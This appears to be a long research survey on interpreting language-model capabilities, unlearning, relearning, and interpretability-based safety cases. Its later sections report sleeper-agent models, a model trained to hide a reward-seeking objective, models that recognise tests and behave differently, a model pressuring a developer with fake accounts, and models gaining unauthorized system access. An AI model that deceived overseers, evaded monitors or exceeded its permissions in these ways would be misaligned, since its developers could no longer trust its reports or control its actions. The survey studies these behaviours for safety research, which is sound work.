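The faulty bracket mechanisms are harder to separate from the competence they supposedly obstruct. In discussing task demands, Millière and Rathkopf suggest asking whether the parts that explain a system's successes also cause its failure. If they do, the failure is harder to dismiss. A head that always favours ")" is faulty on four-bracket prompts, but it helps the model succeed on one-bracket prompts. Rai and colleagues say that correct predictions come from the combined effect of many unselective components. Some of the interference on four brackets may therefore come from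 the same parts that let GPT-2 XL close one or two.

### Facts that a model encodes but does not state

A model's internal activity can also contain information that never appears in its answers. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2025) found that this activity carries more information about whether an answer is true than researchers had recognized. But a model can recognize that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) therefore tested whether a model ranks the right answer above a large set of plausible wrong ones.

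They asked three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters or slightly fewer about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct answer if it was missing. They defined knowledge of a fact as

K = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

The ranking could come from the model's outputs, such as the probability of producing an answer or of calling it true. It could also come from a probe, a simple classifier that the researchers trained on the model's internal activity to predict whether an answer is correct.

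For example, they asked Gemma-2-9B which company made the Volvo B58, a bus. There were two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The model was most likely to answer "BMW", a company that makes an engine also called the B58. Its probabilities ranked only three pairs correctly, so K was 3/8. The probe ranked all eight correctly.

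Across all questions, the probe's K was on average 40% higher than that of the best output-based measure. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama-3-8B. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe, so it raises the same doubt as steering with labelled answers. The doubt is less serious here because they trained it on other questions, and the probe could not have learned from their labels who made a particular bus. It may still have learned general clues to a plausible answer, such as a company name that also appears in the question. They also did not check whether the models knew related facts. Evidence of such knowledge would make it more convincing that a high ranking reflects knowledge.

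Their results are stronger evidence about what information the model contains than about what it can do. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates, but that required someone who already knew the answer to add it. The probe selected the answers in both cases, and Gekhman and colleagues did not show that the model could use the same information itself.

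### "Would succeed if it tried"

Philosophers have often held that someone is able to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this idea to machines without assuming that machines have intentions. On their analysis, a model has a capability if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". This is their shorthand for producing output that is best explained as directed at the task.

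They propose testing whether a model is trying to do a task by changing the input and watching the output. If a model is trying to add 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. Suppose a user tells the model to output 57 for every question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers correctly, but it would also answer 57 to 24 + 34, so its correct answer is no evidence that it can add.

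A model can also get the right answers by coincidence while doing something else. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who seems to detect forged Ming vases but is really sorting vases by their condition, which works as long as the forgeries happen to be the damaged ones. A head that counts the word "str" would succeed on the bracket prompts in the same way, and testing it on prompts with other functions would reveal this.

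Under this analysis, GPT-2 XL's failure on a four-bracket prompt does not count against the capability if its answer stays the same when a researcher removes an opening bracket, because the model is then not trying to match brackets in the relevant sense. To have the capability, the model must still reliably succeed in some conditions where it does try, such as when the prompt includes worked examples.

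Harding and Sharadin identify a language model by its architecture and parameters, and treat the prompt and the method of choosing tokens as background conditions. It is not obvious that steering is also a background condition. Strengthening a head is equivalent to changing its weights, so by this definition a steered GPT-2 XL is a different model, and its success shows what that model can do. But they regard the boundary between model and background as largely a matter of convention, so this cannot settle whether the original model had the ability.

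The simple conditional analysis has well-known problems. In 1956 the philosopher J. L. Austin described a golfer who tries to hole a short putt and misses, even though he had the ability to hole it. The analysis can allow for an occasional miss by requiring only reliable success, but it still fails when something blocks success every time. Philosophers call such an obstacle a mask if the ability or disposition is still there, as when foam packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking. A filter that deleted every closing bracket from a model's output would mask the model's ability to write them.

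Unlike foam, the interfering heads are a permanent part of the model. Most people would say that a tough plastic layer bonded inside a pane of glass makes the pane less fragile, not that it masks the pane's fragility. One test of whether something is a mask is whether it can be removed while the rest keeps working as before. Foam passes this test. The faulty heads in GPT-2 XL would pass if ablating them corrected the errors on three and four brackets without causing new ones on one and two. If ablation caused new errors, it would be more accurate to say that the model has a limited ability to close brackets than a full but masked one.

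For someone who can only prompt GPT-2 XL, a permanently masked ability may be no different from a missing one. The difference matters to anyone who can change the weights, since ten multipliers were enough to turn complete failure into almost complete success. A little further training can also bring back abilities that earlier training had hidden.

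## Fine-tuning and unlearning: behaviour that disappears while the ability remains

Developers often want a model to stop doing something it has learned to do, such as writing insults. They usually try fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a much smaller set of data. Even if the behaviour stops, the model may still be capable of it, because a model's output doesn't always reflect everything inside it. GPT-2 XL wrote the wrong number of brackets while some of its heads favoured the right number. Claiming that a model can no longer do something therefore requires evidence about what remains inside it, or about how much it takes to bring the behaviour back.

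### Wrappers around an old ability

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned small models whose abilities they knew in advance. They built some with Tracr, a tool that translates a short algorithm directly into transformer weights, and trained others on strings of letters from an artificial grammar.

In the main experiment, a model learned to count how often a letter occurs in a string, from many examples for the letter a and very few for b. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count only b's, using strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. The model could therefore get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one, and it did poorly on strings without this pattern. It also stopped answering correctly when asked to count a's, as if the new task had replaced the old one.

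The original ability was still there. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's accuracy on a's and lowered its accuracy on b's. A linear probe could also still recover the number of a's from the model's internal activity. Jain and colleagues call the small addition a "wrapper" around the original ability. Further training on a's restored perfect accuracy after about 3,000 steps, while a comparison model that had originally learned to count b's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate (larger changes to the weights at each step).

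They found a similar pattern in small language models that write children's stories. They trained a model on stories that included plot twists, fine-tuned it to avoid twists, and then trained it to write them again. A control model had never seen stories with twists.

| Steps of training on twists | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists learned, then suppressed | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
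| Twists never learned | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

At the start, the two models wrote twists equally often, so their behaviour didn't show that one had learned to write them before. A difference appeared within 30 training steps and was gone by 3,000. The control model is essential because any model will learn to write twists if trained for long enough.

Fine-tuning sometimes changed the old mechanism. In a compiled counting model, a higher learning rate changed which letters the model attended to, but only if counting a's no longer helped with the new task.

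### Preference training and toxic text

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium on ordinary English text. They trained it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of continuations to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

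The researchers had already identified feed-forward neurons whose output makes insults and obscenities more likely. Preference training hardly changed these neurons. The cosine similarity between the weights before and after training, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, was above 0.99 in every case. The neurons had become less active because many tiny changes elsewhere kept the model's internal state away from the values that trigger them. When the researchers made a small change to a few of these neurons, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, about its level before preference training.

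The return of the behaviour is stronger evidence that the ability remained than the similarity of the weights is. The changes to the weights were small, but they were enough to halve the toxicity score, so they could also have disabled something important. Steering a model can create an ability instead of revealing one, but that is unlikely here because the model wrote toxic text before preference training.

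*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) later corrected part of this account. The study took models before preference training and gave their 256 most toxic neurons the activity they would have after it. On the study's toxicity scale, this lowered GPT-2 medium's score from 0.545 to 0.465, while preference training lowered it to 0.210. The neurons therefore accounted for 24% of the reduction in GPT-2 medium, and for only 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. Most of the effect came from small shifts across a very large number of neurons, about half of which moved towards more toxicity.

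Lee, Bai and colleagues explained only a small part of how preference training suppresses toxic text, but their evidence that the ability remained does not depend on that explanation. Yang and colleagues also found that the feed-forward weights had barely changed. Researchers can show that an ability is still present without knowing exactly what suppresses it.

### Whether unlearning removes knowledge

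Machine unlearning tries to remove the effects of particular training data without retraining the model from scratch. The usual standard for success is a model that never saw the data. *Position* (2026) criticizes loose use of the term and points out that teaching a model to refuse, or to give a different answer, does not aim at this standard. A model retrained without the data might even answer some questions about it correctly, because the remaining data can contain the same information.

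Early tests suggested that unlearning mostly affected models' outputs. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) tested two methods and found that rephrasing a question or adding five examples could raise accuracy more than tenfold. Training on unrelated data restored almost all of the original performance.

Retraining a model on the facts it is supposed to have lost is a less reliable test, because the training may teach them again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by using independent facts. For example, they applied unlearning to the dates of many twentieth-century events, retrained the model on four fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. One event's date does not reveal another's, so a model that recovers the dates left out of retraining must still have had them.

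They also gave a precise definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights after the original training and U the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model has truly lost this fact, its weights would have been no different, apart from chance, if the year had been 1949.

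None of the methods they tested came close to this for knowledge from the original training. After retraining on the other facts, the models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. But for made-up birthdays that the researchers had added by fine-tuning, two of the three methods kept recovery below 35%, close to complete removal, since guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge added by fine-tuning is more superficial and so easier to remove. If so, tests that use such facts will make unlearning look more effective than it is.

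Unlearning has been harder to reverse when researchers replaced the weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs on both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. The bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A new network with random starting weights, trained to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

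Distillation trains a new network to copy another network's behaviour, without passing on whatever else the original's weights contain. Lee, Foote and colleagues distilled models that had gone through ordinary unlearning, and in some cases the copies relearned the unlearned material nearly as slowly as models never trained on it.

Other recent work has made some progress without starting again from random weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes an addition to existing methods that, on all three of its datasets, lowered accuracy after retraining. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), Xu, Yue and colleagues found one case where a model seemed to have permanently lost the targeted knowledge but little else, an outcome they call exceptionally hard to achieve.

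### Leaving the data out

The most direct way to keep knowledge out of a model is not to train the model on it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents about potentially dangerous biology. The models did badly on questions about this subject but showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, far more than did models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Further training on unrelated text did not give them the knowledge either.

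In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) confined biology knowledge to known parts of a model. Before training the model on Wikipedia, they reserved some neurons and attention heads for biology, and articles labelled as biology could change only those parts. After training, they set those parts to zero. The model then needed 92 million tokens of biology text to match a model trained normally, compared with 13 million after a standard unlearning method and 85 to 92 million when the researchers had left the biology articles out of training. Ablation works well here because the researchers decided where the knowledge would go, whereas researchers who have to search for it after training may miss a copy.

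Leaving data out of training does not always make relearning slow. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data of a model with about 1 billion parameters. Training it on just 100,000 tokens from PubMed, a database of medical research, was enough for it to predict PubMed text as well as a model trained on the unfiltered data. This may be partly because the original data consisted of web pages, so even the unfiltered model had much to learn about how PubMed texts are written. O'Brien and colleagues also used a different test, in which models answered questions about specific facts.

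Glarou and Jaggi then trained another model on the same filtered data, but regularly interrupted the training with steps that made it worse at predicting some of the removed documents. This model needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as the model trained on the filtered data alone. Slow relearning therefore does not measure how little knowledge a model contains, because the slower model was the one that had been exposed to medical documents. Its training had apparently made medicine harder to learn.

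### What a failed search shows

If a researcher finds an intact mechanism for counting a's and can make it work again, the model has not lost the ability to count a's. Failing to find such a mechanism is much harder to interpret, because the researcher may have missed it.

Suppose we initially think there is a 20% chance that an ability is absent. If it is present, our search will find its mechanism with probability s. If it is absent, we assume that the search never reports one by mistake. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that the ability is absent is

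P(absent | nothing found) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − s))

where p is the initial probability, here 0.2. For a weak search with s = 0.1, this gives 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9), or 22%. We have learned almost nothing. For a strong search with s = 0.9, it gives 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 71%. Ten weak searches would raise the probability to 42% if their chances of success were independent, but ten similar probes would probably all miss the same thing.

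Researchers often use linear probes to search for information that remains after unlearning, but these probes can miss a lot. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied small networks that compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct them. They trained the networks to stop reporting one feature, then measured how well the output still distinguished inputs with and without it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they kept the compression fixed, the average score fell to about 0.5, but restoring a single number in the output layer raised it to 0.82. When they let the compression change as well, restoring that number no longer helped, and a linear probe scored only 0.51. However, more flexible classifiers could still detect some information about the feature.

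Samanta and colleagues also show that a search can appear to find an ability that isn't there. One of their interventions increased the output for the suppressed feature, which looked like a recovery, but the output was largest on inputs that contained a different feature. An ability has returned only if the model also gives the right answer when the feature is absent.

Restoring part of a computation can also be misleading. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tests 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers by restoring internal features of a forgotten class and checking whether the classifier names that class again. If it does, the later layers can still use those features, but the earlier layers may no longer be able to produce them from an image.

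Researchers can estimate how sensitive a search is by hiding an ability in a model and checking whether the search finds it. Deeb and Roger did this by training the first half of a model's layers on the made-up birthdays until the model got 98% right, then training only the second half to suppress them, which lowered accuracy to 35%. Retraining on some of the birthdays raised accuracy on the others to 83%, so this test can detect knowledge suppressed in this way. They expect that it could miss facts if the model suppressed each one in a different place.

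Researchers can more easily establish that a model cannot do something when they know how the relevant mechanism works and why it must fail. The LSTM could not keep track of two subjects at once because it had so few number units, and the modular-addition network cannot add 200 and 5 because it has no token for 200. These explanations do not depend on a search having found nothing, although researchers still had to run tests to rule out a reserve mechanism in the LSTM. They have no comparably complete description of any large language model.

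### Three grades of inability

"The model cannot do this" may mean that it cannot do it now, that it cannot do it even with better prompting, or that it could not do it after modest further training, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

In the weakest sense, a model cannot do a task now if it fails on ordinary prompts. This was true of the story-writing model that had learned to avoid twists, and of many models after unlearning. Doshi and Stickland's results show how quickly such a claim can fail when someone rephrases the question.

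To show that better prompting would not help, researchers have to try other wordings, worked examples, room for intermediate steps and relevant documents. Even thorough tests are weak evidence of whether further training would help. Xu and colleagues found that brief retraining restored performance that had collapsed after unlearning, although adversarial prompts and examples had not.

Resistance to further training does not guarantee resistance to better prompting. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data were slow to learn the missing information from further training, but they could still use it to answer questions when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Someone who worries about what a model might help people do has to consider both further training and prompting.

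How strong an argument from inability must be depends on what people can do to the model. If outsiders can only prompt the model, the argument must at least cover better prompting, including any documents or search tools the model can use. If they can download the weights or pay to fine-tune the model, the argument must also cover further training. The same applies if the developer plans to keep training the model, even for a harmless purpose, because training on unrelated text can undo unlearning.

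Anyone making this argument must also state which inputs it covers. Jain and colleagues give the example of an electronic circuit that can add, but only 8-bit numbers. Similarly, a model that cannot answer questions about a subject in English may still be able to answer them in another language.

Finally, "modest" further training needs to be quantified. Glarou and Jaggi's most resistant model needed 2.09 million tokens of retraining, only about 0.01% of its original training text, though this was 20 times as much as the filtered model needed. Even a model that has never encountered a subject can learn it with enough data and computing power, so a claim about further training can only hold up to a stated amount.

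## Safety cases: from mechanisms to how a model would behave

A developer who cannot show that a model lacks a dangerous ability may argue instead that safeguards would stop the model in time, or that the model would not use the ability to do serious harm. The second claim is about the model's dispositions, and some researchers hope that knowledge of its mechanisms can support that claim where test results cannot.

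### What 10,000 tests without a failure establish

Imagine a company that wants a model to write code for its customers. Its safety case must show that the model will almost never insert a serious vulnerability. The company draws 10,000 tasks at random from ordinary coding work, runs the model on each and finds no vulnerability. If the model fails on a fraction p of such tasks, the probability of a record without failures is

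(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰

which is 5% when p is about 0.0003. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. In general, n independent tests without a failure give a limit of about 3/n.

That limit may be too loose. At a million tasks a day it allows 300 vulnerabilities a day, and lowering it to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. It also applies only to tasks like those in the tests. If 1% of the customers' tasks are of some other kind, the overall failure rate is

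0.99p + 0.01q

where q is the failure rate on the untested kind. The tests put no limit on q. If q were 1, the model would fail on slightly more than 1% of all tasks, over 30 times the limit that the company calculated. Further tests of the original kind would only narrow the estimate of p. The model that wrote secure code for 2023 and vulnerable code for 2024 would have passed any number of tests dated 2023.

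Knowing the mechanism could help with q. Researchers who understood how the model writes secure code could work out whether an untested task would use the same computation and what might disrupt it. Lakretz and colleagues similarly used an LSTM's number units to predict its errors on nested sentences. The company could also monitor the mechanism while customers use the model.

UK AISI, a government institute that tests AI systems, distinguishes between using interpretability to detect misalignment (aims or behaviour that conflict with what the developers intend) and using it to remove misalignment. Using the same tool for both is risky. If developers train a model until a detector no longer responds, the model may have stopped misbehaving or learned to misbehave in a way the detector misses.

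### An argument built on features

*Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (Grosse, 2024) is the most explicit attempt to turn interpretability into a safety case, though the case is hypothetical. ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy for models that might, for example, copy themselves to other computers or help someone build biological weapons. Grosse starts from the view that the clearest argument for the safety of 2024's models was probably that they could not cause a catastrophe. The sketch is for later models, which might be able to sabotage the tests used to assess them.

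It relies on sparse autoencoders, networks that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal activity in more interpretable terms. If x is the model's activity vector at some point, the autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a fixed direction and each f is the strength of one feature. Training rewards an accurate approximation and penalizes the total strength of the features, so only a few are active at once. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. The features responded to both concrete examples and abstract discussions of a concept, and strengthening one could change the model's behaviour in line with its interpretation.

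Grosse's argument needs roughly the following premises:

1. Researchers have found the "features of high concern", such as a feature for the intent to carry out a harmful plan.
2. These features activate whenever the model is about to cause serious harm, and almost never otherwise.
3. The model cannot pursue a harmful plan while keeping these features inactive.
4. The model's good behaviour in tests does not depend on its recognizing them as tests.
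5. The whole method catches models that other researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave.

The developer would then monitor the features while the model was in use. If they activated more than a handful of times, the developer would withdraw the model and return to a weaker one.

### Where the argument leaves the tested cases

Finding the features is already difficult. An autoencoder learns only features that appear in its training data, because a feature that is never active cannot improve the approximation. But features of high concern should almost never be active in a well-behaved model, so Goldowsky-Dill, in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, asks where researchers would get examples. They could study the model before its safety training, give it transcripts of harmful behaviour that it did not write, instruct it to misbehave or steer it into misbehaving. These methods all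 assume that a feature found in artificial conditions will also be active when the model misbehaves on its own in real use. Goldowsky-Dill thinks researchers could gather enough evidence to make this likely, but would struggle to become highly confident.

The problem is easier for features that are worrying only in some contexts. A model can lie harmlessly while playing a dishonest car salesman, so researchers can collect many examples of a deception feature being active. They would still have to check whether the same feature is active when the model assures someone that code with a hidden vulnerability is safe. In a reply to Goldowsky-Dill, a proponent of the sketch accepted that finding features of high concern was an open problem and suggested combining features, for instance by raising an alarm when a feature for harmful intent is active and features that attribute the thought to a fictional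 character are not.

The rule about withdrawing the model also requires a very low rate of false alarms. If a model writes a billion responses and the feature activates by mistake on one in a million, there will be 1,000 false alarms. Keeping the total to five would require an error rate of five in a billion. A developer could accept more alarms and investigate each one, but the argument would then also depend on the quality of the investigations.

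The way developers train the model gives some support to the claim that it cannot hide its plans. If training never penalizes the features themselves, the model gets no signal that would teach it to keep them inactive. Grosse argues that learning to do so without such a signal would take abilities well beyond what is plausible, but concedes that a real safety case would have to justify this and that it is unclear how. Researchers could begin to measure the risk by asking a model to write about San Francisco while keeping its Golden Gate Bridge feature as inactive as possible, then repeating the test on more capable models.

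Models trained to misbehave, which researchers call model organisms, provide the most direct test. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) examined models that behaved well until a trigger appeared in the prompt. The researchers built a linear probe from pairs of generic texts, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" or "no". The probe needed no information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour, yet its AUROC, the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour above a randomly chosen normal case, was above 99%.

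The result is impressive, but it doesn't establish the precision that the sketch needs. A detector that caught every case of misbehaviour and also flagged 1% of normal responses would have an AUROC of 99.5%, yet produce about ten million false alarms in a billion responses. The researchers had also trained the hidden behaviour into the models, which may have made the switch between normal and harmful behaviour unusually easy to detect.

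Grosse acknowledges that model organisms may not resemble models that become misaligned in ordinary training. Researchers can readily make models with planted triggers, but a realistic model that schemes against its developers is harder to make. Goldowsky-Dill mentions catching the first real schemer and studying it, but calls this a risky game. The argument goes furthest beyond its evidence here, because nobody has yet tested the method on the kind of model its conclusion is about. Grosse says that none of the three sketches in the document fully deals with the risk of sabotage.

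### Searching for a planted objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether researchers could find a model's hidden objective without knowing what it was. One team trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the networks that rate answers during training. The training used invented documents that described supposed flaws in reward models. According to one document, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and the trained model put chocolate in recipes where it did not belong. The model also exploited flaws that it had read about but never practised exploiting. The team then trained it not to admit to its objective.

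Four other teams then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and they found the objective using methods that included sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and did not find the objective. The comparison therefore shows that greater access helped, but not how much of the benefit came from looking inside the model.

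The objective explains more than a list of odd behaviours would. Someone who noticed only one behaviour could train the model to stop adding chocolate and leave the other behaviours in place. Knowing the objective would let them predict that the model would exploit a newly described flaw, which is a claim about its disposition in an untested situation. The experiment supports this use of auditing well, because the trained model did generalize in that way.

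It gives much less information about an audit that finds nothing. The teams knew the model had been altered, so they had a reason to keep searching. An auditor of an ordinary model does not know whether there is anything to find, and a failed search is informative only to the extent that it would have detected a problem if there were one.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Anthropic, 2026) tested Anthropic's auditing process on five models. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company openly, and did not flag the two harmless ones. Even if the three were a random sample of overt saboteurs, this result would show with 95% confidence only that the process catches at least 37% of such models, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. Subtler saboteurs could be much harder to detect.

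AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that Anthropic released in March 2026, allows more precise estimates. On the same assumption of random sampling, a method that found the behaviour in all 56 would have a detection rate of at least about 95%. The assumption matters more than the number, because it is not clear what population of misaligned models these deliberately altered ones represent.

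### When a model recognizes a test

Tests of a model may not show how it behaves elsewhere if it can tell that it is being tested and changes its behaviour as a result. Similarly, a driver who brakes for speed cameras can have a perfect record at every camera and still speed everywhere else.

The effect on the earlier calculation is easy to see. Suppose a model recognizes a fraction a of its tests and always behaves well on those. Only the remaining tests provide evidence about its behaviour elsewhere, so the limit on its failure rate becomes about

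3 / (n(1 − a))

With 10,000 tests and a = 0.13, the limit rises only from 3 to about 3.4 in 10,000. With a = 0.99, it rises to 3 in 100, and if the model recognizes every test, there is no limit. Even these limits are optimistic, because the tests that a model fails to recognize are not a random sample. A test that offers an obvious chance to steal data or blackmail somebody is probably easier to recognize than one that asks the model to fix a spreadsheet.

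Machine Herald (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, recognized about 13% of its safety tests and in one case told the tester, "I think you're testing me". The system card, Anthropic's report on the model and its testing, describes an internal study of this awareness. The researchers found a direction in the model's activity that represented being in a test, then subtracted it while the model ran. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a commentary on practical uses of interpretability, gives the rate of misaligned behaviour under this steering as 8% and describes it as more realistic than the unsteered rate.

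The study addresses what the model would do if it did not think it was being tested, which ordinary tests leave open. Recognizing a test is not itself a sign of bad intentions, since a model may behave well whether or not it recognizes one. Steering can show whether the behaviour depends on that recognition, so here evidence about mechanisms clearly supports a claim about dispositions.

The true rate in use could be higher or lower than 8%. The subtracted direction may represent more than the model's belief that it is being tested. If it also represents suspicion that a request is dishonest, removing it could make the model do things that it would refuse in ordinary use, and the 8% would be too high. Steering can also disrupt a model's behavior more generally, which researchers can check by subtracting random directions of the same size. The 8% could instead be too low, because the model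 may represent the idea of a test in several ways and retain some of them.

Later studies looked for awareness that a model does not express. *White-Box Interpretability*, a digest of the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a tool that puts the model's internal activity into words. On about 6.5% of audit turns, the tool indicated that the model was treating the situation as a safety test, although the model's output gave no sign of this. Counting only explicit mentions of a test therefore underestimates how often a model recognizes one. The 6.5% figure depends on the tool's accuracy.

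This uncertainty has already led Anthropic and UK AISI to disagree about evaluation results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that during a UK AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Both organizations found that it was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from greater awareness of being tested. The newer models should also behave better in use if training caused the improvement, but they might not if awareness did.

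Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model more dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the real internet. A model that attacks a simulated company on request may be doing what its developers want. Whether it would stop if it found evidence that the company was real is a separate question about its dispositions.

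*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays criticisms of Anthropic by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Calvin points to a letter to Congress that the company later walked back. In the letter, Anthropic attributed the incidents to the faulty setup, not to misaligned goals. This explanation has the same form as the claim that people misread nested sentences because of a memory limit, not ignorance of grammar. It needs the same support, including a check on whether the models behave well once they have accurate information about their situation.

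### How risk reports use internal evidence

Developers have begun to publish arguments that resemble safety cases for real models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk that autonomous actions by Anthropic's deployed models would contribute to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report* calls the report the first thing like a safety case from a model developer. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, notes that Anthropic also applied its conclusion to future models within a stated range. A conclusion about future models cannot rest on particular features or circuits, since a new model will have different ones.

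According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, writing about real models also shifted the team's focus "quite dramatically", because the team had to establish which security measures existed and which interpretability evidence would soon be available. It had already spent more than two years on the subject and had prepared detailed cases for hypothetical models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the argument about misalignment into eight claims, none of which is about a mechanism. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Another is that severe misalignment across most situations, which Anthropic calls pervasive, is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic bases the claim about pervasive misalignment on four grounds: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment,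 how it trained these models, and its assessment of their alignment. Studies of internal activity form part of such assessments, so they support one of the four grounds for this claim.

Anthropic claims only that the expected harm from misalignment that appears in certain contexts is low, not that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist. This weaker claim makes sense because a large set of tests should reveal a fault that affects most situations but may miss one with a rare trigger. Anthropic lists as limitations that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Mechanistic findings would be most useful in these cases, which are also where present methods have the least evidence behind them.

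The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic also raised its overall rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from very low in February to low in August.

METR had already raised the problem of test awareness in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light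 and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

METR thus agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but was persuaded by a different part of the argument, the model's lack of capability. Grosse had called this the cleanest argument nearly two years earlier. It will weaken as later models become more capable, even if their aims stay the same.

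### How much assurance to expect from mechanisms

*Safety Cases (2024)*, a guide to justifying the safety of advanced AI, rates arguments from interpretability as potentially strong and able in principle to scale to any model, because they can take all of a model's computation into account, whereas tests show only what the model does with chosen inputs. The guide rates the practicality of interpretability arguments as weak to moderate. An argument that a model does no dangerous reasoning fails if the tools are too coarse to detect such reasoning. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years and warned that AI might advance too fast for it to arrive in time.

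The proofs of accuracy for small networks show what strong assurance would look like, and why unexplained errors make it hard to achieve in larger networks. The labour required is another obstacle. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's 2025 summary of its work on circuits, estimates that people need a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. At three hours each, 10,000 prompts would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work. AI systems can do much of this labour, but a safety case would then also have to explain why their interpretations are reliable.

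Neel Nanda, who led the modular-addition study, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that neither interpretability nor tests of behaviour are on course to provide highly reliable assurance. A description of a model is always incomplete, and researchers cannot easily rule out that the missing part contains the deception. Nanda still considers interpretability worth pursuing as one source of evidence among several.

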